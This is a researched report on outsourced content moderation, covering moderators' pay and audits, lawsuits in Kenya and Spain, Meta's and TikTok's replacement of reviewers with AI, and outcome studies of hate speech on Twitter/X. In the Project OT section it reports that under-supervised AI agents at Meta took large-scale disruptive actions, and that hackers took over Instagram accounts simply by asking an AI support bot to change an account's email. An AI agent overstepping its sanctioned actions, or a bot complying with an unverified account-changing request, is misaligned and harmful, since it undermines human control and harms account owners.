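Platforms directly employ few of the moderators in these counts. Just before Musk took over Twitter, 96% of its moderators worked for contractors. Sarah Roberts, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies moderation, considers this normal: "Almost all moderation agents are contractors" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022, *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts*). Platforms and outsourcing firms rarely publish their contracts, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from lawsuits, journalists and interviews with moderators.

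### From the rulebook to the weekly audit

In the usual arrangement, the platform writes the rules, supplies the review software and sets targets for speed and accuracy. The outsourcing firm hires and pays the moderators and trains them in those rules. Auditors then re-review a sample of their decisions, and the platform uses the scores to check whether the firm is meeting its targets.

Mahlet Yilma Lemma, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, described her recruitment and work in an affidavit that appears in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), an early ruling in a lawsuit by dismissed moderators. In 2019 Sama, Meta's outsourcing firm in Kenya, advertised for Amharic-speaking "call center agents" at a salary of more than $500, presumably a month. Lemma moved from Ethiopia to take the job and learned what it involved only during the training, which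 lasted about a month. By her account, Meta controlled the training materials, software, work standards, number of moderators and their pay.

Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019) describes the audits at another Facebook contractor, Cognizant. Auditors at its Phoenix site checked 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions a week against a 95% accuracy target. Newton later reported a 98% target at Cognizant's Tampa site.

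Such a small sample measures one person's accuracy only roughly. A moderator with 50 audited decisions can get two wrong and still meet a 95% target, but one who is right 95% of the time would get three or more wrong in 46% of weeks by chance. Across a whole site, these chance variations mostly average out, so the audits measure the outsourcing firm's accuracy much more reliably than any one moderator's.

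### Pace and pay

Newton's reporting and the Kenyan cases give figures for two sites:

| | Cognizant, Phoenix (2019) | Sama, Nairobi (2019 to 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Items per day | Up to 400 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Time per item | Under 30 seconds | 60 seconds or less |
| Accuracy target | 95% | Unclear |
| Pay per hour | $15 | About $1.50 to $2.40 |

The Nairobi targets come from Lemma's affidavit. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks, a moderator would have about 58 seconds per item to review 500 items, and about 29 seconds to review 1,000. Lemma said trainers told moderators to watch only the first and last 15 seconds of each video. A moderator who did so would see 5% of a ten-minute video and could easily miss a killing in the middle. Meta could truthfully count that video as reviewed by a person, so high reported coverage may include many cases that nobody examined properly.

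Reported pay at Sama varies by source. TIME reported in 2022 that some staff earned as little as $1.50 an hour, according to MediaWell's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya*. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama recruited in 2019, put his own pay at about $2.20 an hour. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives 60,000 shillings ($414) a month for eight-hour days, or about $2.40 an hour for a five-day week. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying substantially more would distort local labour markets.

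None of this establishes what is typical, because people who sue or talk to reporters are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, and lawyers choose the most damaging details. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) gives an estimate of 100,000 people working for such contractors worldwide. The 187 moderators in the main Kenyan case are about 0.2% of that number.

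Conditions elsewhere might be better or worse. Moderators at Sama signed non-disclosure agreements, and many were migrants whose work permits depended on the job, so others with similar complaints may have kept quiet. The affidavits are better evidence of instructions, such as the rule about videos, because managers presumably gave them to everyone doing the same work. They are much weaker evidence of how many moderators develop psychological problems. Estimating that would take a random sample that included people who left without complaining.

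### What the courts have decided

The largest American case ended without a ruling on the facts. Selena Scola, a contract moderator in California, sued Facebook in 2018 after developing post-traumatic stress disorder. Facebook settled in 2020 for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also agreed to change the review tools, for example by muting videos by default. It could do so even though the moderators worked for other companies, which supports Lemma's point about who controls the work.

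Kenyan courts have so far ruled mainly on whether the moderators can sue Meta. Motaung brought the first case in May 2022. Sama had fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta says it never employed him.

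The second case began in March 2023, after Sama announced it would dismiss its Facebook moderators. The moderators argue that the layoffs were retaliation for complaints and organising, and allege that Meta told its next contractor, the Luxembourg firm Majorel, not to hire them. Sama says it has always followed Kenyan law, and Majorel has declined to comment on the litigation, according to The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

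In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta "owned the job", Nation reported in *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*. The finding rested partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Ongaya ordered Meta and Sama to keep the jobs in place and pay the moderators until a full hearing, according to Foxglove (2023), a British nonprofit that supports the moderators. Mediation failed that autumn, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. Meta lost its appeals over jurisdiction in September 2024.

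The disputed facts have not yet been tested in court. *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (Capital Business, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to face cross-examination. The director had stated in an affidavit that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, which the moderators dispute. The two cases, now joined, had no hearing date at that point. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November a Kenyan campaign group was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

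A third Kenyan case deals more directly with how much review Meta provides. Two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group allege that Facebook amplified hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war and moderated them too slowly or not at all. Among other things, they want Meta to employ enough moderators with the necessary language skills. Nothias notes that the High Court agreed in April 2025 to hear the case. If they win, Meta could face a legal minimum for its moderation staffing in the region.

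### How three contracts ended

| Firm and site | Who ended the work | Notice | Jobs | Languages affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant, several countries, 2019–20 | Cognizant | About four months in Phoenix and Tampa | About 6,000 | Unclear |
| Sama, Nairobi, 2023 | Disputed | 80 days | 260 | Amharic, Tigrinya, Hausa and Zulu, among others |
| Telus, Barcelona, 2025 | Meta | Unclear | 2,062 | Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese |

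Cognizant announced in October 2019 that it would leave this kind of moderation because the work did not fit its strategy. Newton had exposed conditions in Phoenix and Tampa earlier that year. Facebook said it would add reviewers at a Texas site run by another contractor, Genpact. Facebook had not chosen to end the work, but it had to replace trained reviewers within months. A platform that relies on contractors can therefore lose reviewers it meant to keep.

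Sama's staff heard two explanations for its exit. Lemma said that managers told a staff meeting on 10 January 2023 that Meta had refused to renew the contract. According to the redundancy notice, Sama itself had made the decision because it wanted to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. The last working day was moved from 28 February to 31 March. Sama offered 15 days' pay for each year of service plus a month's salary. Because it had started moderating for Facebook in March 2019, even its longest-serving moderators would have received about three months' pay.

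Nation reported that Majorel was already recruiting while Sama was laying people off, so Meta may have kept moderators for most of the languages. But it lost some who had spent years reviewing posts about the Ethiopian war in Amharic and Tigrinya, and would have known its factions and insults. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* reports that no Sama moderator who applied to Majorel got an interview. A month's training could teach their replacements Facebook's rules, but probably not much about the war.

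Telus had moderated content for Meta in Barcelona since 2018. Meta's lawyers told a court that the layoffs of Telus moderators there resulted from Meta's decision to end the contract, and that Meta's relationship with the Telus subsidiary was "purely commercial". The main unions had agreed to a redundancy package, but a smaller union, FIST, wants the court to annul the layoffs. FIST alleges that they were retaliation, as more than half of the workers had taken legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reported in September that a decision was pending.

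Meta still had many Spanish-speaking moderators elsewhere in late 2025. The effect on Catalan and Hebrew is harder to see because neither is an official EU language. A platform could therefore lose every Catalan moderator without any change in the figures it publishes by language.

### Easy to end, cheap to keep

These cases suggest that outsourcing makes human review fragile. A platform can end a contract without dismissing anyone itself, leaving the contractor to deal with severance, unions and work permits. The contractor may have little other work to offer. In April 2026 Sama gave notice to 1,108 more people in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), though it is unclear what work they did.

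Notice can also be much shorter than Sama's. Melissa Ingle, a contract data scientist who wrote programs to find political misinformation on Twitter, lost access to her work email one Saturday in November 2022. The contracting firm sent notice two hours later. Roberts estimated that Twitter had dismissed more than 3,000 contractors that weekend. Twitter had lost so few contract moderators by the following May that most of those dismissed must have either done other work or returned.

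Companies don't always cut contractors first. Twitter cut a much larger share of its directly employed moderators than of its contract moderators. In July 2026, TikTok also announced plans to cut the jobs of 667 direct employees in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there, mostly in trust and safety. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the local union expected the first dismissals about a month later. That would be less notice than Sama's moderators received.

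Outsourcing may also keep some review going that a platform would otherwise not pay for. In wages alone, one hour of a moderator's time in Phoenix in 2019 cost about as much as seven hours in Nairobi at Motaung's rate. A platform that had to pay Phoenix wages everywhere might well decide to do without Tigrinya reviewers. Outsourcing firms can also add people quickly. A recruit at Sama was reviewing real posts within about five weeks. Facebook turned to another contractor after Cognizant left, and again after Sama left. In those cases outsourcing seems to have made the reviewers easy to replace without ending human review. But Meta decided in 2026 to use fewer vendors, so it may not replace the next contract that ends.

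The stronger objection to outsourcing is that it distances moderators from the people who can change the rules. For *Behind the Screen* (2019), Roberts interviewed moderators at a large Silicon Valley company that she called MegaTech. They worked for a contractor on one-year contracts and had to take a break before any second year. One of them objected repeatedly to a rule under which blackface did not count as hate speech by default, but the company's policy staff kept it. The policy staff may have had good reasons, and employees lose such arguments too. But a contractor who has to leave after a year has less chance to build influence, and the company loses whatever that person has noticed about the rules.

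Moderators in Nairobi were more distant from the Meta engineers who could fix Facebook's software. Those reviewing posts about the Ethiopian war could remove them one at a time, but if the third Kenyan lawsuit is right, the software was also spreading similar posts. Non-disclosure agreements barred the moderators from warning anyone outside the company, so they depended on Sama's managers to pass on what they saw to Meta, a client Sama could not risk annoying.

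The lawsuits could improve moderators' conditions but also reduce their number. Liability to reviewers makes them more expensive to employ, whereas liability for harm to users gives a company more reason to keep them. Motaung is suing for outsourced moderators to get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees. Better-paid moderators would probably stay longer and have more reason to speak up, but Meta would also save more by replacing them with software.

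## Company tests and insider accounts: replacing moderators with AI

Meta had begun replacing moderators with AI by the spring of 2026. In March, Meta (2026) announced that newer AI systems would take on more of the moderation on Facebook and Instagram "over the next few years" and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Accenture is one of those vendors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The new systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Older classifiers often struggle with satire and new slang, and Meta expects language models to handle both better.

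### Half of human review requests by June

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta promised to switch to the AI only once it had consistently done better "in all of our tests".

In its early results, Meta reported that AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating the most-copied celebrities fell by more than 80%. But Meta chose which results to publish, and none covered bullying or hate speech, where a moderator often has to work out what a joke means.

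By June, language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta wanted to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year, but Meta said its reason was quality. Contractors would lose work first as Meta let their contracts expire, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

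Software that takes half of the cases removes less than half of the work, because it presumably takes the easy ones first. Suppose a queue holds 800 easy cases that take 30 seconds each and 200 hard ones that take three minutes each, for a total of nearly 17 hours of work. If software takes 500 of the easy cases, moderators still have 12.5 hours of work. If a manager then cut the team in half, the remaining moderators would have to hurry or leave a third of that work undone.

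Some cuts may have been that deep. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one of several Meta employees the Guardian interviewed in November, who described "skeleton teams", some cut "by at times half or two-thirds of their staff". This is one person's description, and it's unclear which teams it covers or how much work they had left.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

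Meta's main reply to such criticism is that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. It gave the Financial Times these figures in June, and Harrison Dupré reported that it gave the Guardian the same figures in November as the result of its "latest tests". Around June, Meta was also telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. Performance is unlikely to have stayed exactly the same through five months of rollout and a change of model, so Meta may have been repeating an old result.

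Meta's public statements leave out the number of posts in the test, the languages, the method for deciding the right answer and the definition of a mistake. The definition alone could reverse the conclusion. Suppose people review 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, and the AI then reviews the same posts:

| | Human reviewers | AI, if only wrongful removals count as mistakes | AI, if missed violations count too |
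|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 87 | 141 |

Both AI columns fit Meta's two percentages, but users lose fewer harmless posts than before in the first and 41% more in the second. Meta's statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which probably means wrongful removals, but Meta could easily make that explicit.

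An average can also hide poor results in smaller languages. If 90% of the human mistakes in the test were in English and other major languages, and AI made 20% fewer mistakes in those languages, it could make 50% more in the others and still make 13% fewer overall.

The result also depends on who decided the correct answers and which people the AI beat. Meta's models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers. If similar reviewers also set the correct answers for the test, it would count any mistake they shared with the AI as correct. A contractor with under 30 seconds per item, as at Cognizant's Phoenix site, is much easier to beat than a specialist with five minutes. Meta could have spent some of its savings on giving moderators more time, but the published result doesn't compare the AI with moderators who had that extra time.

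Finally, a random sample of posts would contain few death threats or suicide notes. An AI could do well on such a sample and badly on the cases that matter most, especially if every mistake counted equally. Meta made a narrower claim in 2025, when it wrote that language models were outperforming people "for select policy areas", according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). Doing better on average is a weaker standard than doing better in every test, which is what Meta promised in March.

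Meta could settle much of this fairly cheaply by having an outside group judge a few thousand posts in each of several languages without seeing the earlier decisions. Meta could then publish how often human moderators and AI each wrongly removed posts or wrongly left them up.

### What employees saw

The employees' main complaint is that AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. One told the Financial Times that the models also "shadow-ban" harmless posts, hiding them without telling the user. The same employee said there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others said Meta didn't adequately measure how well the models performed, which Meta denies.

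They also say that mistakes have become harder to fix. An employee told the Guardian that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case. Meta replied that users can appeal. Both statements may be true, because a person doesn't necessarily read the appeal. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals over lost accounts, but its announcements don't include the same promise for single posts. The same software that deleted the Manila student's photograph might therefore also decide the student's appeal. Users also can't appeal a shadow ban they don't know about.

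There is little outside evidence on this point. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of Meta accounts in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. But the new systems only started rolling out in March, and a group like this hears about more cases as it becomes better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken the rules.

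Like the moderators who sued, employees who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than average, and some are defending their own jobs. They can't judge the AI's average error rate well, but they are better placed to know that a team no longer exists or that nobody answers when they escalate a case. A test on a sample of posts couldn't detect either problem.

### Project OT

Meta hoped to replace other workers as well as moderators. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation by Katie Paul for Reuters, describes Project OT (Organisation Transformation), a plan that Zuckerberg and his senior executives made in January. AI agents would do much of the daily work, and smaller groups of employees would supervise them. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, in one wave in May and another in November. Zuckerberg called off planning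 for the second wave on the night of 19 May. Meta went ahead with the first the next day and cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its staff.

Meta confirmed the plan but said that the 60% figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams, and that those scenarios included moving people to other work. It refused to name the teams and said that several major units were exempt, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. There is therefore no good evidence that Project OT was aimed at moderators. It is still relevant to them, because Reuters obtained internal figures on what happened when AI agents did more of the work:

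| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent dealing with those incidents | +70% |

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (220 per cent more code, 36 per cent more features), the first two figures come from a June post by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and the other two come from other internal posts. Meta declined to comment on the internal data.

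For each feature that reached users, employees spent about 25% more time on major incidents than the year before. So the agents created more work for the employees handling incidents just as Meta was planning to have fewer people. Critics of Meta's plan usually compare the 220% with the 36% instead, which is a bit unfair, since work on infrastructure can be useful without giving users a new feature. The incident figures are also less damning than they look, because incidents rose far less than code changes did.

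Infrastructure teams reported warning signs in March, and an internal post in April warned that agents without enough supervision were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In June, hackers used Meta's AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account. They only had to ask the bot to change an account's email address, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. The bot was apparently the support assistant that Meta launched in March, when it announced its moderation plans. In the same announcement, Meta promoted an AI that could spot account takeovers.

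Cornelißen thinks the cancelled second wave is encouraging because Meta recognised the problem in its own data and changed course. That may be right, but Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Employees were in open revolt by then, and some investors were asking what Meta's spending on AI had achieved. The change may also be temporary. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had improved more slowly than expected, but he still expected benefits within three to six months. His promise of no more company-wide layoffs covers only 2026.

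TechSpot reported that, even without the second wave, some engineering units had lost up to 30% of their people to layoffs and transfers by the end of May. By June, at least 11 units had reorganised into "pods" of three to five people. Gergely estimates that a team needs at least six engineers to take turns responding to faults at all hours. If a pod of that size maintained the moderators' review tool, a fault on a Saturday night could leave every moderator on the shift unable to work.

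### TikTok in Berlin, London and Ireland

TikTok started earlier than Meta. In 2025 it planned to close its trust and safety department in Berlin, which had about 150 employees, and give the work to AI and outside contractors. The union ver.di organised strikes that July to demand severance pay and longer notice. In August, TikTok told staff in London that several hundred trust and safety jobs were at risk. It said it was concentrating this work in fewer places, and some of the work was to move to other European offices and outside firms. TikTok announced the 667 job cuts in Ireland in July 2026. At least in Berlin and London, then, it was partly replacing its moderators with other people, who presumably cost less.

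TikTok defended the London cuts by saying that automation already made more than 85% of its removals. That share, like the later figure of 94.1%, could be high because the software is very good or because few people are left to remove anything.

The 99.2% accuracy that TikTok reported in 2025 is more informative, but if it applied to the roughly 98 million automatic removals in the first half of 2026, about 780,000 of them were wrong. This kind of accuracy also seems to leave out whatever the software missed, so a program that removed only the most obvious spam could score 99.2% and leave every threat online.

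Britain's Communication Workers Union said TikTok was replacing people with "hastily developed, immature AI alternatives". It also objected to the timing, because London staff were about to vote on union recognition. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, pressed TikTok for evidence that users would stay safe.

### The case for replacement

Replacing moderators with AI can still be reasonable. Two tired people may judge the same caption differently, and one person may judge it differently at different times of day. Software can be much more consistent. It is also faster, which matters when a video of an attack is spreading quickly.

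The argument from language coverage seems even stronger. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can add capacity in any of them when needed. It previously covered about 80 languages. Meta has two Latvian-speaking moderators, so even a mediocre AI could be a big improvement for someone who reports a threat in Latvian on a Saturday night. Employees have complained about languages other than English, but this is consistent with Meta's account if the AI is worse than a good Latvian moderator and better than having none on duty. That seems quite plausible to me for small languages generally.

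The best argument for replacing moderators with AI may be that it spares people from looking at terrible things. Facebook has paid to settle a lawsuit over moderators' trauma, and Meta now lists repetitive review of graphic content among the jobs better suited to AI. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who complains that critics object both when moderation traumatises people and when AI takes over the work. Heer agrees that Meta can't win, but partly blames the company's decision to build platforms too big to manage.

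AI moderation doesn't spare everyone from seeing extreme content, because people have to label the examples it learns from. *The Repost* (2026), from Australia's RMIT University, notes that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling such content for an early version of ChatGPT. But a model can apply what it learns from one labelled video to millions of others, so total human exposure should still fall a lot.

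### The jobs that remain

Meta still uses people to write the rules, train and test the AI, decide appeals over disabled accounts and report cases to the police. It describes these as the most complex and consequential decisions. A wrongly deleted post is usually a nuisance, but someone whose account is wrongly disabled can lose a business or years of photographs, and a false report could make an innocent person a suspect. The law is also part of the reason Meta keeps people in these roles, since platforms have to report some crimes, and the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints in the EU.

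The people who test the AI may be the hardest to keep. They need a steady supply of new human decisions to compare with the AI's, because slang and scams change. Once software decides 90% of some types of case, Meta will have to pay people to review posts the software has already handled, to check whether it was right. Meta says it plans to strengthen its specialist team, but it hasn't said how many people that means or how many decisions they will check.

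## Outcome studies: what happened to harmful content

If review staff matter, users should see more harmful posts, or have more harmless ones wrongly removed, after a company loses reviewers. Researchers have looked for these effects most on Twitter, where outsiders could still download large samples of posts when Musk took over.

### Hate speech before and after the sale

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, collected tweets from five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. They kept the 4,437 that contained at least one of 49 hateful words and that Perspective, Google's comment-scoring software, rated as probably toxic. The weekly number of these tweets rose sharply after Musk bought Twitter on 27 October, while the number containing the ordinary word "thing" stayed about level.

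The researchers also followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November. The hateful share of these people's tweets quadrupled immediately after the sale. The way the researchers chose this sample may explain some of the increase. If most of the hateful tweets in those two months came after the sale, the sample would consist mostly of people whose hateful posting peaked then.

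A longer study avoids this problem by counting posts instead of following people. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, used a similar word list for the period from January 2022 to June 2023:

| Estimated weekly average (English) | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
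| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Posts with common English words | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

The researchers scaled these averages up from only about 3,000 hateful posts. The increase still looks real, because it was 44% even without the worst week, and the researchers judged 91 of the 100 posts they read from those their filters selected to be clearly harmful.

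The likes are harder to interpret. The paper reports the increase in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply 32%. Likes on hateful posts rose by more than any of these figures. But likes per hateful post rose only from 2.4 to 2.7, so the total rose mostly because there were more hateful posts. These results cast doubt on Musk's December 2022 tweet that people were seeing less hate speech, though likes are only a rough guide to views.

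X's response times measure reviewers' work more directly. X told eSafety that after the sale, its median response time to reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for posts and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The 20% slowdown for posts is unsurprising because X had kept most of its contract moderators. The 75% slowdown for messages suggests that X gave them a lower priority, although it may also have received more reports. These figures do not measure whether X's decisions were correct.

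### Why the cuts can't take all the blame

Hate speech on Twitter began to rise just before Musk bought the company, while the old staff were still in place. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected him to allow more of it. They say they can't attribute the increase to any particular policy, and the earlier study has the same limitation.

The audience was changing too. Barrie (2022), in *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, followed 961 accounts on or near the far right that had bought the new paid verification badge. Retweets of their posts rose by 70% after the sale, adjusted for how often they tweeted. Retweets of 933 other accounts that had bought the badge rose by 28%. Barrie attributes this to people who agreed with Musk joining the site or becoming more active. A full team of moderators wouldn't have prevented the increase, because retweeting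 a far-right account usually doesn't break any rules.

X also restored many banned accounts, more than 62,000 worldwide according to media reports cited by eSafety. Some were influential accounts that Twitter had suspended for promoting hate. In April 2023, X deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, so a moderator who left an anti-transgender post up after that may have been applying the rules correctly.

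The differences between types of hate also suggest that losing reviewers doesn't explain the whole increase. Having fewer reviewers should make it easier to post any slur, but transphobic posts increased far more than racist or homophobic ones. American politics probably explains part of this difference. In April 2023, a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman set off a boycott and the largest spike in the data. Transphobic posts still stayed well above their earlier level when their worst week is excluded.

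A comparison group would help separate these causes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025), Amalia Álvarez Benjumea, a researcher at Spain's national research council, called the lack of one the study's major limitation. Researchers could apply the same word list to a platform that kept its staff, or compare languages in which X cut many moderators with languages in which it cut few. But soon after the staff cuts, X closed the academic access these studies used. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, said on the same page that such research is now basically impossible.

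### When reviewers had to go home

The pandemic reduced human review for reasons unrelated to views on free speech. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company kept its review teams at home in the spring of 2020 and let software do more of the reviewing. From April to June, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, the most it had ever removed in a quarter, up from 6.1 million the quarter before.

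YouTube removed more videos when it had fewer reviewers. Without enough people to judge doubtful videos, it had to accept either leaving more harmful ones up or taking more harmless ones down. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter After COVID* quotes the company as choosing "potential over-enforcement". YouTube went furthest with violent extremism and child safety, where removals tripled.

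Users appealed about 320,000 of the removals, roughly double the number in the previous quarter, MyJoyOnline reported from the Financial Times. YouTube reversed half of the appealed decisions, up from a quarter, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube removed twice as many videos after switch to AI moderation*. That comes to about 160,000 reinstated videos, roughly four times the previous quarter's total of perhaps 40,000, while removals didn't quite double.

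Not all of this was due to the missing reviewers. People stuck at home may have uploaded more, and much of what they said about the virus was new to the software. There is also no matching figure for harmful videos that YouTube missed, because people appeal only when a video is removed.

In September, YouTube brought back human reviewers. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment required people (Tubefilter, 2020). This is one of the clearest cases of a platform restoring human review because it was worse off without it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The reviewers were at home and presumably still had jobs to return to, and the mistakes hurt video makers, who knew at once when a video was removed and could lose income from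 it. YouTube could have ignored people much more easily if they had only seen more threats because nobody had reviewed them.

Facebook, by contrast, reported that because it had fewer reviewers in the same quarter, it had acted on less suicide and self-harm content, and on less child sexual exploitation content on Instagram. It relied heavily on people to find and judge both. Appeals also fell because Facebook couldn't always offer them, so the low number of reversals isn't evidence that its decisions were accurate. The EFF criticised the company's handling of this period and argued that people must supervise automated moderation and that users must be able to contest it.

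A company that loses reviewers can therefore end up removing too much or too little, and can do both at once in different categories.

### One day on Twitter, five weeks before the sale

The before-and-after studies use Twitter's old staff as the baseline, but they don't show how well those staff moderated content. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using a day of tweets from September 2022, shortly before the takeover.

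They started with all 375 million public tweets from 24 hours, which other researchers had collected about ten minutes after each was posted. From these they drew 540,000 in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under the hate speech policy that Twitter had at the time. In February 2023 the researchers checked which tweets were still online:

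| Type of tweet | Number in the random samples (eight languages) | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 706 | 20% |
| Hateful and violent | 60 | 20% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50% |
| Scam | 147 | 56% |

Even the 20% figure overstates Twitter's moderation. Suspended accounts explain fewer than half of the hateful tweets that disappeared, and users may have deleted many of the others themselves. Twitter had suspended people who posted hateful tweets at about the same rate as people who didn't (8.4% versus 8.2%).

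Enforcement against hate was weak while Twitter still had more than 4,000 trust and safety staff. Twitter was much better at removing scams and pornography, mostly by suspending accounts. Its last transparency report before the sale listed hate speech among the categories it acted on most often. Twitter could have acted that often and still left most hate online, since users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages alone.

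One objection is that Musk owned Twitter for most of the five months. Tonneau and colleagues reply that most removals probably happen in the first weeks, when the old team was still there, and that none of the hateful tweets in their data came from accounts known to have been restored. They also found that some explicit calls for murder were still up ten minutes after posting, but ten minutes is a very strict test. Better support comes from other years and companies. An earlier study found that Twitter had removed 3.6% of hateful English tweets within a month in 2020, and Facebook's rate was about 5% in 2021, according to leaked documents.

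This result also limits how much of the later increase the staff cuts could have caused directly. If Twitter had been removing 20 of every 100 hateful tweets and then stopped, the number online would have risen from 80 to 100. That 25% increase is about half of what the longer before-and-after study found. The rest would have to come from people posting more hateful tweets. Some may have posted more because they no longer feared a ban, which would be an indirect effect of weaker enforcement. The limit is rough because Twitter may have removed obvious slurs more often than other hate.

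The two sets of figures also show that a word list catches only a small share of hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues' estimates imply about 97,000 hateful English tweets a day before the sale, whereas the word-list study's weekly average comes to about 300 a day. The word list may still track the trend, but only if hateful tweets with and without slurs rose together.

### What more reviewers could have done

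Weak enforcement could mean that the job was impossible or that Twitter assigned too few people to it. Software alone couldn't do the job in these tests. At any setting, it either missed much of the hate or flagged large numbers of harmless tweets, often because they were rude without attacking a protected group. GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, caught most of the hate, but most of the tweets it flagged weren't hateful. Newer models may do better, particularly if a platform gives them more context than a single tweet.

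The software was much better at deciding what a person should look at first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that it scored highest. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people decide:

1. Each tweet gets a score for how hateful it seems, multiplied by the logarithm of one plus its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Hateful tweets that are spreading go to the top.
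2. The number of tweets that moderators can review in a day is (moderators × 100 tweets an hour × 8 hours) ÷ 3, because three people check each tweet.
3. Moderators work down the list until they run out of time, and the simulation assumes that they remove every hateful tweet they reach.
4. The result is the share of all early engagement with hateful tweets that went to the ones they removed. This stands in for exposure, since the researchers had no data on views.

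The researchers estimated the number of hate speech moderators from the counts for each language that X reported in 2023. They assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech, its share of X's manual decisions in 2024. If 2,000 people moderated in English, for example, 620 of them would work on hate speech. Those 620 could review about 165,000 tweets a day, or roughly one in every 300 English tweets.

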